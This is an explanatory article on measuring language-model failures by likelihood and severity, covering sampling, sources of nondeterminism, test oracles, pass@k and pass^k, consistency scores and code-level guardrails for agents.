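# Measuring Language Model Failures by Likelihood and Severity Instead of Pass or Fail

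## How a language model produces an answer and how software is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents use LLMs. Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Most programs give the same output whenever they receive the same input, so a test of such a program usually either passes or fails, and the result stays the same until somebody changes the code.

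Pass-or-fail testing suits LLMs poorly because the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next, and the wrong answers range from a misplaced comma to a refund paid to the wrong customer. An alternative is to measure how often a system fails, which conditions make failure more likely, and how much harm the failures do. Knowing how an LLM generates text and what a software test checks helps explain why someone would want these measurements.

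### Generating text one token at a time

An LLM works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then selects one token. The program adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace sampling from a language model back to Claude Shannon in 1948.

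The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and leaves nothing to chance. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners mostly avoid it with LLMs because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual approach is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Plain sampling has its own trouble. Any one odd token is very improbable, but there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often, and the result is a weird sentence. So developers adjust the probabilities before drawing, most commonly with a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

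$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with invented scores:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so Canberra's share is 7.39/11.11. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the scores and lowers the chance of a wrong city from about 33% to about 13%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. As T approaches zero, the top token's share approaches 1 and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

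The program draws a token by a simple lookup, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe step by step in *The Token Not Taken*. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. If the number is 0.70, the model outputs "Sydney" at T = 1, where Canberra's stretch ends at 0.665, and "Canberra" at T = 0.5, where that stretch ends at 0.867.

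Those numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so sampling is repeatable if everything else is also the same. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, gives both the same seed, and checks that they write identical text. Companies that sell access to language models promise less. Cohere, for example, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

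Testers cannot set the temperature on some of the strongest current models and must use the provider's sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which cannot be done with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit it, and some values produce an error. Where a service does offer temperature zero, that usually means greedy decoding, though small numerical differences on shared servers can still change the output.

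One early token can change everything after it, because the model computes the scores for each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already selected. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different 20-token continuations, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance and check them all.

Often the paths differ only in wording. The differences matter more when the LLM is part of an agent, a system that runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools such as databases and email. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that might query a database for records whose status is "active", or for those whose status is either "active" or "pending". The two queries are nearly identical as text, but they return different records, and the agent's next steps build on those records. A run is therefore one generated answer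 for a chatbot and one complete attempt at the task for an agent.

### What a software test checks

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, break a test into an input, the program under test, its output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Their running example is a function called isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. To test the function, a programmer gives it the input 1900 and writes down the expected output, false. An assertion, a line of code stating a condition that must hold, compares the function's output with the expected one. The verdict is a pass if they match and a fail if the function returns true.

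Here the oracle is the value that the programmer wrote down, so it is only as good as the programmer's knowledge. For example, the AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* mistakenly offers sin(π) == −1 as a test that will never fail unless a later change breaks the program. The sine of π is 0, so every correct program would fail this test. Even with the right value, the test would need a small tolerance because computers store π only approximately. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may also differ from another's, since building software is partly a social process.

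For many programs, nobody knows the right output beforehand and working it out by hand takes a lot of work, so testers use partial checks. Mughal and Bilal mention an assertion that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4, and a test that runs the function twice on the same year and requires the same result. Both checks are useful, but they can miss errors. If the programmer of isLeapYear forgot the exception for centuries, the function would wrongly return true for 1900. The assertion would pass because 1900 is divisible by 4, and the repeat check would pass because the function would return true both times.

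Free text makes the comparison even harder. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that a test of the form "expected equals actual" struggles when many different outputs are acceptable. If the expected answer is "Canberra", an exact comparison fails the correct reply "It's Canberra." Searching the reply for the word "Canberra" fixes that case, but it also passes the wrong answer "Sydney, although many people think it is Canberra." Ma and colleagues do not reject the old methods, which still work on the ordinary code that makes up most of an LLM application. This code prepares inputs, extracts fields and handles errors. The difficulty is in testing the model itself.

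### Flaky tests

Some conventional software tests, called flaky tests, pass on some runs and fail on others even though nobody has changed the test or the code. Engineers expect a failure to mean that somebody broke something, so they treat flakiness as a defect. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) explains that a test provides useful feedback only if it has the same outcome every time on the same version of the code.

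Reported rates of flaky tests vary widely. The same review cites a report from Google that around 16% of its tests were flaky. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a count of 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186 in open-source Python projects, which is under 1%. The two figures probably should not be compared directly, because the count depends on how many times people run the tests as well as on the software. A test that fails once in ten thousand runs usually looks stable over a hundred.

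The causes of flaky tests usually lie outside the program's main logic. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud software, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. They attributed the difference mainly to race conditions (where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first), inconsistent build configurations and mismatched versions of other software. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests that exercise whole applications. It identified a cause for only 36 of them, and the largest group, 27% of all 86, came from unstable networks or outside services.

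Testers' standard remedy for this kind of variation is a test double, a stand-in that behaves the same way every time, such as a fake database that returns prepared results. The AI Alliance argues that this works because the variation in ordinary software comes from peripheral components, which a developer can replace while still testing the part that matters. In an LLM application, that part is the model itself, and its output varies. Replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer is a good way to test the code around it, but doesn't show what the model would have answered.

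### Deterministic, correct and predictable

A system is deterministic if the same input, under the same settings, always produces the same output. It is correct if its output meets the criterion for a right answer. It is predictable if its user can tell beforehand, well enough for the purpose at hand, what it will do. People often confuse these properties. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* complains that a fixed temperature of 1 is "useless if you want only deterministic answers and no-hallucination", as though determinism prevented hallucination. Cohere titles its guide to seeds "How to Get Predictable Outputs", though a seed only makes outputs repeatable.

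Greedy decoding can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. If we swap two scores in the Australian example, so that Sydney has 2 and Canberra has 1, it answers "Sydney" on every run, and a test that checks only whether the answer stays the same will pass. With these scores, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the chance of a wrong answer from about 76% to about 88%, because a lower temperature favours whichever answer the model already scores highest, right or wrong.

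Software can also be correct without being deterministic. Many programs need a function that returns a new unique identifier on every call. The function receives the same input each time and must never return the same output twice, so making it deterministic would introduce a bug.

A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic because it runs a fixed algorithm from a fixed seed, but a person watching the numbers still cannot guess the next one. An LLM under greedy decoding is similar. Even if the servers repeat its answer exactly, the user has to run the model to find out what the answer is. A slightly reworded question is a new input, and determinism does not guarantee that the model will answer it the same way.

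A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. For example, a customer-service agent might word its replies differently each time but always pass refund requests to a human, so a customer who wants a refund knows what will happen.

### Two meanings of "deterministic rule"

Someone who proposes making an LLM system safer with deterministic rules may mean either of two different things. The first is that a rule-based program should produce the answer. For example, a program that applies the leap-year rule to 1900 computes "false" without using an LLM. If the rule is right and implemented correctly, the answer is right every time.

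A fixed rule can also check an answer that something else has produced. For example, an LLM can answer the question about 1900, and one line of code can then compare its reply with "no". This comparison is deterministic because the same reply always gets the same verdict, but the LLM may reply differently on the next run, which can change the verdict. A fixed rule therefore doesn't make the system it checks more repeatable, but it can stop certain outputs from taking effect. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking an agent's actions this way before the agent carries them out. A rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment will still allow a refund of the right size to the wrong customer.

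The same distinction matters for the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a run violates a criterion the testers stated beforehand and so counts as a failure. A grader that applies a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same output. Mughal and Bilal also describe LLMs as graders, which read an output and judge it as a human reviewer would. An LLM grader generates its verdict token by token, like any other LLM output. If an LLM grader's verdict changes between two runs, the system may have produced a different answer, or the grader may have judged an equally good answer differently.

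## Why one pass or one fail does not settle a test

A programmer who runs isLeapYear on 1900 once and gets "false" will normally stop worrying about 1900. That confidence rests on four premises:

1. The result repeats, so one run shows what every run on that input would do.
2. The oracle recognises every right answer and rejects every wrong one.
3. The inputs that the tester tried stand for the inputs that nobody tried.
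4. All failures count alike, so a tally of passes and fails is a fair summary.

Ordinary software doesn't always meet these premises either. Flaky tests violate the first, and a wrong expected value violates the second. Engineers can usually fix these defects, but with an LLM all four premises are unreliable in normal operation. Setting the temperature to zero helps with the first, but less than people expect.

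### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the program takes the token with the highest score, so a different answer means that the scores have changed. They change because computers round. Floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most non-integers, keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, a computer adding 23.4 to 1,230 would round the result from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Adding from left to right gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. The post also includes a script that shuffles the same eight numbers 10,000 times, adding them up each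 time. Their true sum is 0, but the script produces 102 different totals, all very close to 0.

An LLM computes its scores from a very large number of such sums, and the order of the additions can differ between two runs of the same program. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for this is mostly wrong, namely that GPUs, the chips that run most LLMs, do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they arrive. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same numbers each time, and text generation normally avoids the few operations that add numbers in order of arrival.

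The main cause is that a server processes several users' requests in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can do whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Exactly the same batch would produce the same answers again, but a user controls only one request in it.

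Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a test of the birthplace would have passed every time. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often a difference in wording changes a test's result.

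Rounding errors are small, so they change which token is most likely only when the top two have almost equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499. If rounding lowers "eggs" by 0.001 and raises "butter" by 0.001, "butter" becomes the most likely token, and the model writes the rest of the recipe to follow it.

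Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise in the probabilities themselves. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each, in batches with other questions, on four open models and four kinds of chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The raw scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. At T = 1, a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by roughly

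$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

If the score moves by 0.02, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.005, and a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.0002.

Greedy decoding is sensitive to fewer tokens than that range suggests, because a token with a probability of 0.8 remains the most likely choice even if its probability shifts slightly. When the program samples, these shifts slightly change the odds of each draw. Fu and colleagues expect this to affect the text noticeably, though the effect is probably small compared with the variation that sampling adds on purpose. They also suggest that a tester could estimate how fragile an answer is from a single run by counting the tokens with middling probabilities, which would take much less computation than repeating the run many times.

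Long answers contain more of these tokens, and a single change can alter the rest of the answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately.

### Cached text can change the answer too

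Servers also keep a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, so a new request with the same opening needs less work. This saves a lot of time for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. But the cached results may come from sums done in a different order than a fresh computation would use.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not interfere. Small open models, run at temperature zero, used software tools to work through 80 multi-step tasks. With reuse of cached text switched off, a second run matched the first in every token, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With reuse switched on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks. When the experimenters compressed the model's 16-bit numbers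 to about four bits, as people often do to fit a model on a cheaper machine, the figure rose to 82.5%.

The same 16-bit model changed its answer to only 3.5% of single maths questions. A task chains about ten requests, so if each had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of tasks would change. The comparison is rough because the two workloads differ, but chaining seems to account for most of the gap.

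In 20 of 1,300 comparisons on the maths questions, one of the cached and uncached answers was right and the other wrong. The cached answer was right in 13 of these cases and the uncached answer in 7, and the study detected no net change in accuracy. Individual tests can therefore switch between pass and fail with no change to the model, while the overall score barely moves. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer GPU, so the rates may be quite different for large models on busy commercial servers.

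### The price of repeatable answers

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post by the developers of the open-source serving program SGLang, describes a deterministic mode that builds on this work.

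Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in that mode when running an 8-billion-parameter model. The slowdown was larger when only some requests needed repeatable answers, because all the requests in a batch go through the same calculations. With 11 requests in progress, the server generated 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode, but about 415 if just one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

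Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens by the fast, unrepeatable method and checks them afterwards. The check recomputes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system discards the original token and everything after it, then continues from the checked one. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. When one request in 11 needed repeatable answers, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to full speed.

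All of this helps people who run their own servers. A tester who uses a model through somebody else's service depends on what the provider offers, and can easily miss that the provider doesn't let testers set the temperature. For example, OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores the temperature setting for that model. A tester who asks for temperature zero may not notice that the request had no effect.

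### Does determinism bring back pass/fail testing?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers shouldn't dismiss run-to-run differences just because LLMs are probabilistic. This seems right for debugging. An engineer can study a failure that repeats exactly, change something and check whether the failure is gone. But if the answer depends on the server's load or cache, the failure may disappear on replay for reasons unrelated to the change.

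Determinism restores the first premise, at least for one model on one combination of hardware and software, but not the other three, so testers still can't treat a deterministic LLM like any other program. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time. A near-tie also remains a near-tie after somebody fixes the order of the additions. In the recipe example, deterministic serving would always produce eggs or always produce butter, but a small rewording of the prompt or a new GPU could change which one. Under deterministic serving with fixed settings, 1,000 runs of the same test give a tester no more information about the model than one run does.

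When an agent is tested, its environment can vary as well as the model's answers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. A tester can replay recorded tool results to make the whole run repeatable, but the test then covers only the situation in the recording.

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism for a different reason. They think variation is useful and removing it does harm. For example, self-consistency, a method that samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, works only if the solutions can differ. They also argue that testing only a single greedy answer misses the rest of the distribution. They report that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrased or reordered versions, and that rare dangerous outputs appeared only when they drew many samples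 and varied the prompts.

Most of this is an argument against greedy decoding or against judging a model from one run, and it does little to weaken the case for repeatable arithmetic. SGLang's deterministic mode, as Gond and colleagues describe it, still allows sampling with a seed, so a tester can try 100 seeds to see how the answers vary and later replay any run that failed.

Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is very valuable for debugging and some audits, but they would rather developers aim for a stable distribution and stable meaning. A distribution is stable when the share of successful runs stays the same from day to day, and meaning is stable when the outcome stays the same even if the wording changes. A single pass is poor evidence of either kind of stability.

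### What an LLM test case has to include

Even when runs are repeatable, someone has to decide which outputs are right. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues divide an LLM test case into four parts: the system under test, the goal, the oracle and the inputs. The system includes the code, the model and the model's settings, so changing the temperature creates a new system to test. The goal is broken down into properties that an oracle can check.

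Their running example is a program that labels each user report for a software project as BUG, FEATURE, INVALID or DUPLICATE. A tester can easily check that the output is exactly one of these labels and that the same report gets the same label on every run. A program that labelled every report BUG would pass both checks, so the tester also needs an oracle to determine whether the label is right.

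Dobslaw and colleagues contrast LLM testing with the usual testing of machine-learning systems. An image classifier normally gives the same photo the same label every time, so testers look at how results vary across many photos. An LLM may label the same report BUG on one run and FEATURE on the next, so results can vary within a single test case as well as between cases. They therefore distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one output, from an aggregated oracle, which combines several judgements by a stated rule. For example, the system might fail if any run breaks a safety requirement, or pass if most runs are polite. The judgements can come from several runs, or from several gradings of the same output when an LLM is the grader. None of the six popular open-source testing tools they examined offered an explicit way to combine repeated runs on the same input.

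They also had DroidAgent, an agent that operates Android apps, try to create a flashcard deck called "Computer Science" ten times with GPT-4o and ten times with GPT-3.5, both now old models. It succeeded nine times with GPT-4o and once with GPT-3.5. In the failed GPT-4o run, it strayed from a permission pop-up into the app's information page. A single run with each model would probably have shown a pass for GPT-4o and a fail for GPT-3.5, without showing that the opposite result was possible for either.

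The successful GPT-4o runs took seven or eight actions. In one of the two runs printed in the paper, the agent selected the text field and typed the name in one step; in the other, it took two. An oracle that compared the actions with a single reference list would wrongly fail one of these runs. The paper's sample test instead checks that the deck's name is on the screen and that the agent took fewer than 20 actions. GPT-3.5's only successful run would fail this test because it took exactly 20.

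A strict scoring program can also distort a whole experiment. The one in *Same Request, Different Answer* at first accepted only the answer format the prompt asked for, and it marked between 13% and 37% of the uncached answers wrong for formatting alone. This reversed the apparent ranking of the model's compressed versions and inflated the number of changed verdicts about fourfold. The experimenters fixed the problem by rescoring the stored answers.

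When testers of conventional software don't know the right answer, one partial check they use is metamorphic testing, which compares related runs. For example, a search for flights on Monday shouldn't return more results than the same search for any day of the week. Dobslaw and colleagues regard metamorphic testing as a limited form of aggregated oracle. Testers of deterministic programs need such comparisons mainly when they don't know the right answer, but testers of LLMs need several runs even when they do, because they also want to know how often the model will give that answer.

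### Untested inputs and unequal failures

The years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 are enough to test the leap-year rule. Every other year follows the same path through the rule as one of these, which a programmer can confirm by reading the code. In general, though, a program may work on every date anybody tried and then crash on the first one too large for its storage. Still, a tester has reason to expect a program to treat similar inputs alike.

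Reading an LLM's prompt gives a tester no reason to assume that the model will treat similar inputs alike. It may label two reports differently because of their wording, even if a person would treat them as the same. For the labelling program, Dobslaw and colleagues suggest testing at least 50 reports for each label, three harmless reformattings of every report, and two near-miss paraphrases for a fifth of them. That makes 880 inputs, without repeating any runs. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will handle another input the same way.

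Teams that build conventional software rank bugs by how serious they are, but a plain pass or fail still works for them because they generally mean to fix every failing test, and a fixed bug stays fixed until somebody changes the code again. Dobslaw and colleagues point out that for LLM systems, passing every test is often neither feasible nor the goal. If a team decides to release a system that fails in 3 runs out of 100, it needs to know whether those failures were clumsy sentences or refunds to the wrong people, and the 97% pass rate doesn't show which.

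### What fixed rules still do well

Code outside the model can make some properties certain, however much the model's output varies. Suppose that an agent proposes an action, and the program carries it out only if it belongs to a set A of allowed actions. Then, whatever the probabilities of the model's proposals,

$$P(\text{the program carries out an action outside } A) = 0$$

as long as the check works and every action goes through it. Nobody needs to sample the model to establish this. The check is ordinary code, so ordinary tests suit it, and a tester can feed it forbidden actions by hand instead of waiting for the model to propose one.

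The same check is worth much less if it runs only during testing. If a tester examines 100 outputs and all have the right format, the next one probably will too, but it may not. If the program checks every output in live use and rejects the bad ones, no badly formatted output gets through.

In the labelling program, for example, an ordinary function first looks for an existing report of the same problem. If it finds one, the program returns DUPLICATE with that report's number and never calls the LLM. The code therefore guarantees that the label agrees with the function on every run. If the function finds nothing, the LLM chooses among the other three labels, and only its instructions tell it to output a single label and nothing else. Testers can sample outputs to see how often it complies, or add a line of code that rejects anything else.

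Format, arithmetic, permissions and spending limits all suit this treatment, and in each case the model can still make a mistake that the rule allows:

| Rule in code | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The label must be one of four | No other text gets through | The label is the wrong one |
| The program adds up the invoice itself | The total matches the listed prices | The model misread a price |
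| The agent's account can only read the database | The agent changes no records | The agent reads the wrong customer's record |
| Purchases may not exceed $500 a day | The day's total stays within $500 | The agent spends $40 on the wrong item |

These guarantees depend on details that conventional testers know well. If the program checks each purchase separately, two $300 purchases that arrive together may both go through, because the program approves the second before recording the first. Race conditions like this one cause many flaky tests.

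A rule also enforces only what someone wrote down. Dobslaw and colleagues recommend fixed checks, such as blocklists, for safety requirements, with one violation enough to fail the system. A blocklist can guarantee that certain words never appear, but a model can still give a harmful reply by expressing the same thing in other words.

A blocked action may also leave the task undone. If the model proposes too large a refund in 1 run out of 20, the limit protects the company's money, but the customer doesn't get the right refund unless the program tries again or passes the case to a human. Testers have to run the model many times to find out how often it proposes something the rule blocks and how often it proposes something allowed but wrong, because both rates depend on the model itself.

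## Correctness as a probability

An LLM that answers a question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others has some probability of getting it right. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the question and measuring how often the answer is correct. But a test normally averages results over many questions, and two systems with the same average can behave very differently.

### Each input has its own probability

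The prompt-level failure probability is the chance that one run on one fixed input is a failure, under fixed settings. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over a stated set of inputs. If input $i$ has failure probability $q_i$ and makes up a share $w_i$ of the set, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i w_i\,q_i$$

Most published measures count successes instead, so the formulas below use the success probability, $p_i = 1 - q_i$.

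Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, but it doesn't have a 35% chance of succeeding on either task. If the two tasks became equally common, the overall rate would rise to 50% without any change to the agent.

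The average can also rise while some tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training that rewarded completing tasks. On 104 simulated banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The measured rate went up on 69 tasks and down on 28. Some of the drops are probably due to chance, because each task had a limited number of runs, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know to check for them.

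### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose that assistant A always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 10, while assistant B solves every task with probability 0.9. Both have a failure rate of 10%. Now pick one of the tasks at random and run it five times:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All five runs succeed | 0.90 | 0.59 |
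| At least one of the five succeeds | 0.90 | 0.99999 |

For A, the result depends only on which task is chosen, because all five runs turn out the same way. For B, five successes in a row have probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and five failures in a row have probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

A's developers can find the ten tasks it always fails by running every task a few times, and then fix those tasks or pass them to a human. B's developers can't do this because its failures aren't confined to particular tasks. Retrying helps B a great deal if someone can recognise a failed run, but it doesn't help A at all.

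Testers call the chance that all of k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. For a test with n equally weighted tasks and independent runs,

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^{\,k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the average success rate. For larger k, they have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising A's average of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, but its pass^5 is actually 0.90. Calculating from the overall average gives too low a pass^k and too high a pass@k whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. B therefore has the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k of any assistant that scores 90%.

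In practice the tester doesn't know $p_i$ and has only C successes in N runs. The standard estimate of pass^k for a task looks at every possible group of k runs out of the N and counts the groups with no failure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 8 of 10 runs succeed and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimated probability that all five runs succeed is 22%. Raising 8/10 to the fifth power gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this simpler estimate is too high on average because it is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so the same success can count several times. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures.

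### Two real models with nearly the same score

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated user and works in a set of databases, and a program then checks that the databases have ended up in exactly the right state. Each model made 20 attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, had almost the same average:

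| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is more like assistant A, and Kimi-K3 is more like B. The standard estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, which is 46% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for Kimi-K3. Their pass@20 scores are 71% and 94%, respectively. Li and colleagues report higher pass^20 scores, 46.9% and 17.6%, because they use a simpler estimate that gives partial credit to a task solved in 19 of 20 runs. A model that fails a task 20 times in a row may still be able to solve it, though more failed runs would be stronger evidence that it can't.

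### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

pass@k suits work where somebody can cheaply check each attempt and throw away the bad ones. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for five versions of a function and keep one that passes. Without such a check, five answers of which one is right may be worse than useless, because the user has to guess which one it is.

pass^k suits work where every run reaches a customer or changes something. If a company has an agent prepare the same report on each of 20 working days, pass^20 is the chance of a month without a failure. Agents also make retries less attractive than pass@k suggests. Li and colleagues restored the databases before every attempt, but at a real company a failed first attempt may already have cancelled the customer's booking.

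*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to measure capability and pass^3 to measure reliability. Pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

A measure that doesn't match how a model is used can miss a real improvement. The extra training clearly raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate, but Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant difference in pass@5, and pass@20 barely changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. A tester who looked only at pass@20 would miss this improvement, which customers who get only one attempt would notice.

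### Consistency

Some testers want a single number for how much the outcome varies between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of

$$(2p_i - 1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Assistant A therefore scores 1, and assistant B scores 0.8² = 0.64. Two of B's runs on the same task get the same verdict 82% of the time, because both succeed with probability 0.81 and both fail with probability 0.01.

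Two properties of the formula affect comparisons between models. With few runs, the estimate is too high on average. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a task with p = 0.5 gets an average score of 0.2 instead of 0. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can't score below 0.64, which is B's score, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1.

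A high consistency score doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked older open models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if the model picked the same option at least nine times. Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 98% to 99% of the questions, depending on the temperature, but was consistently wrong on 29% of all the questions.

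Consistent answers were more likely to be correct when sampling was more random. At a temperature of 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B answered 53% of the questions consistently, and 81% of those answers were correct. At a temperature of 1.0, it answered only 11% consistently, but 94% of those answers were correct.

### What disagreement between runs proves

Although agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, disagreement can prove that something is wrong. Suppose that only one answer is correct. If two runs give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Let e be the chance that a single run is wrong and D the chance that two runs differ. The chance that at least one of two runs is wrong can't be more than e + e, so

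$$D \le 2e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e \ge \frac{D}{2}$$

If two runs of the program that labels user reports give the same report different labels 20% of the time, the program mislabels that report at least 10% of the time, because at least one of two different labels must be wrong. The tester can work this out without knowing the right label. However, 10% is only a minimum. If the program chooses the same wrong label on every run, the labels never differ, but the error rate is 100%.

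In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) developed this argument for programs that LLMs write. They ran the programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs instead of the text, because the same function can be written in many ways. They had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks from two public benchmarks, and ran them on about 1,000 automatically generated inputs per task.

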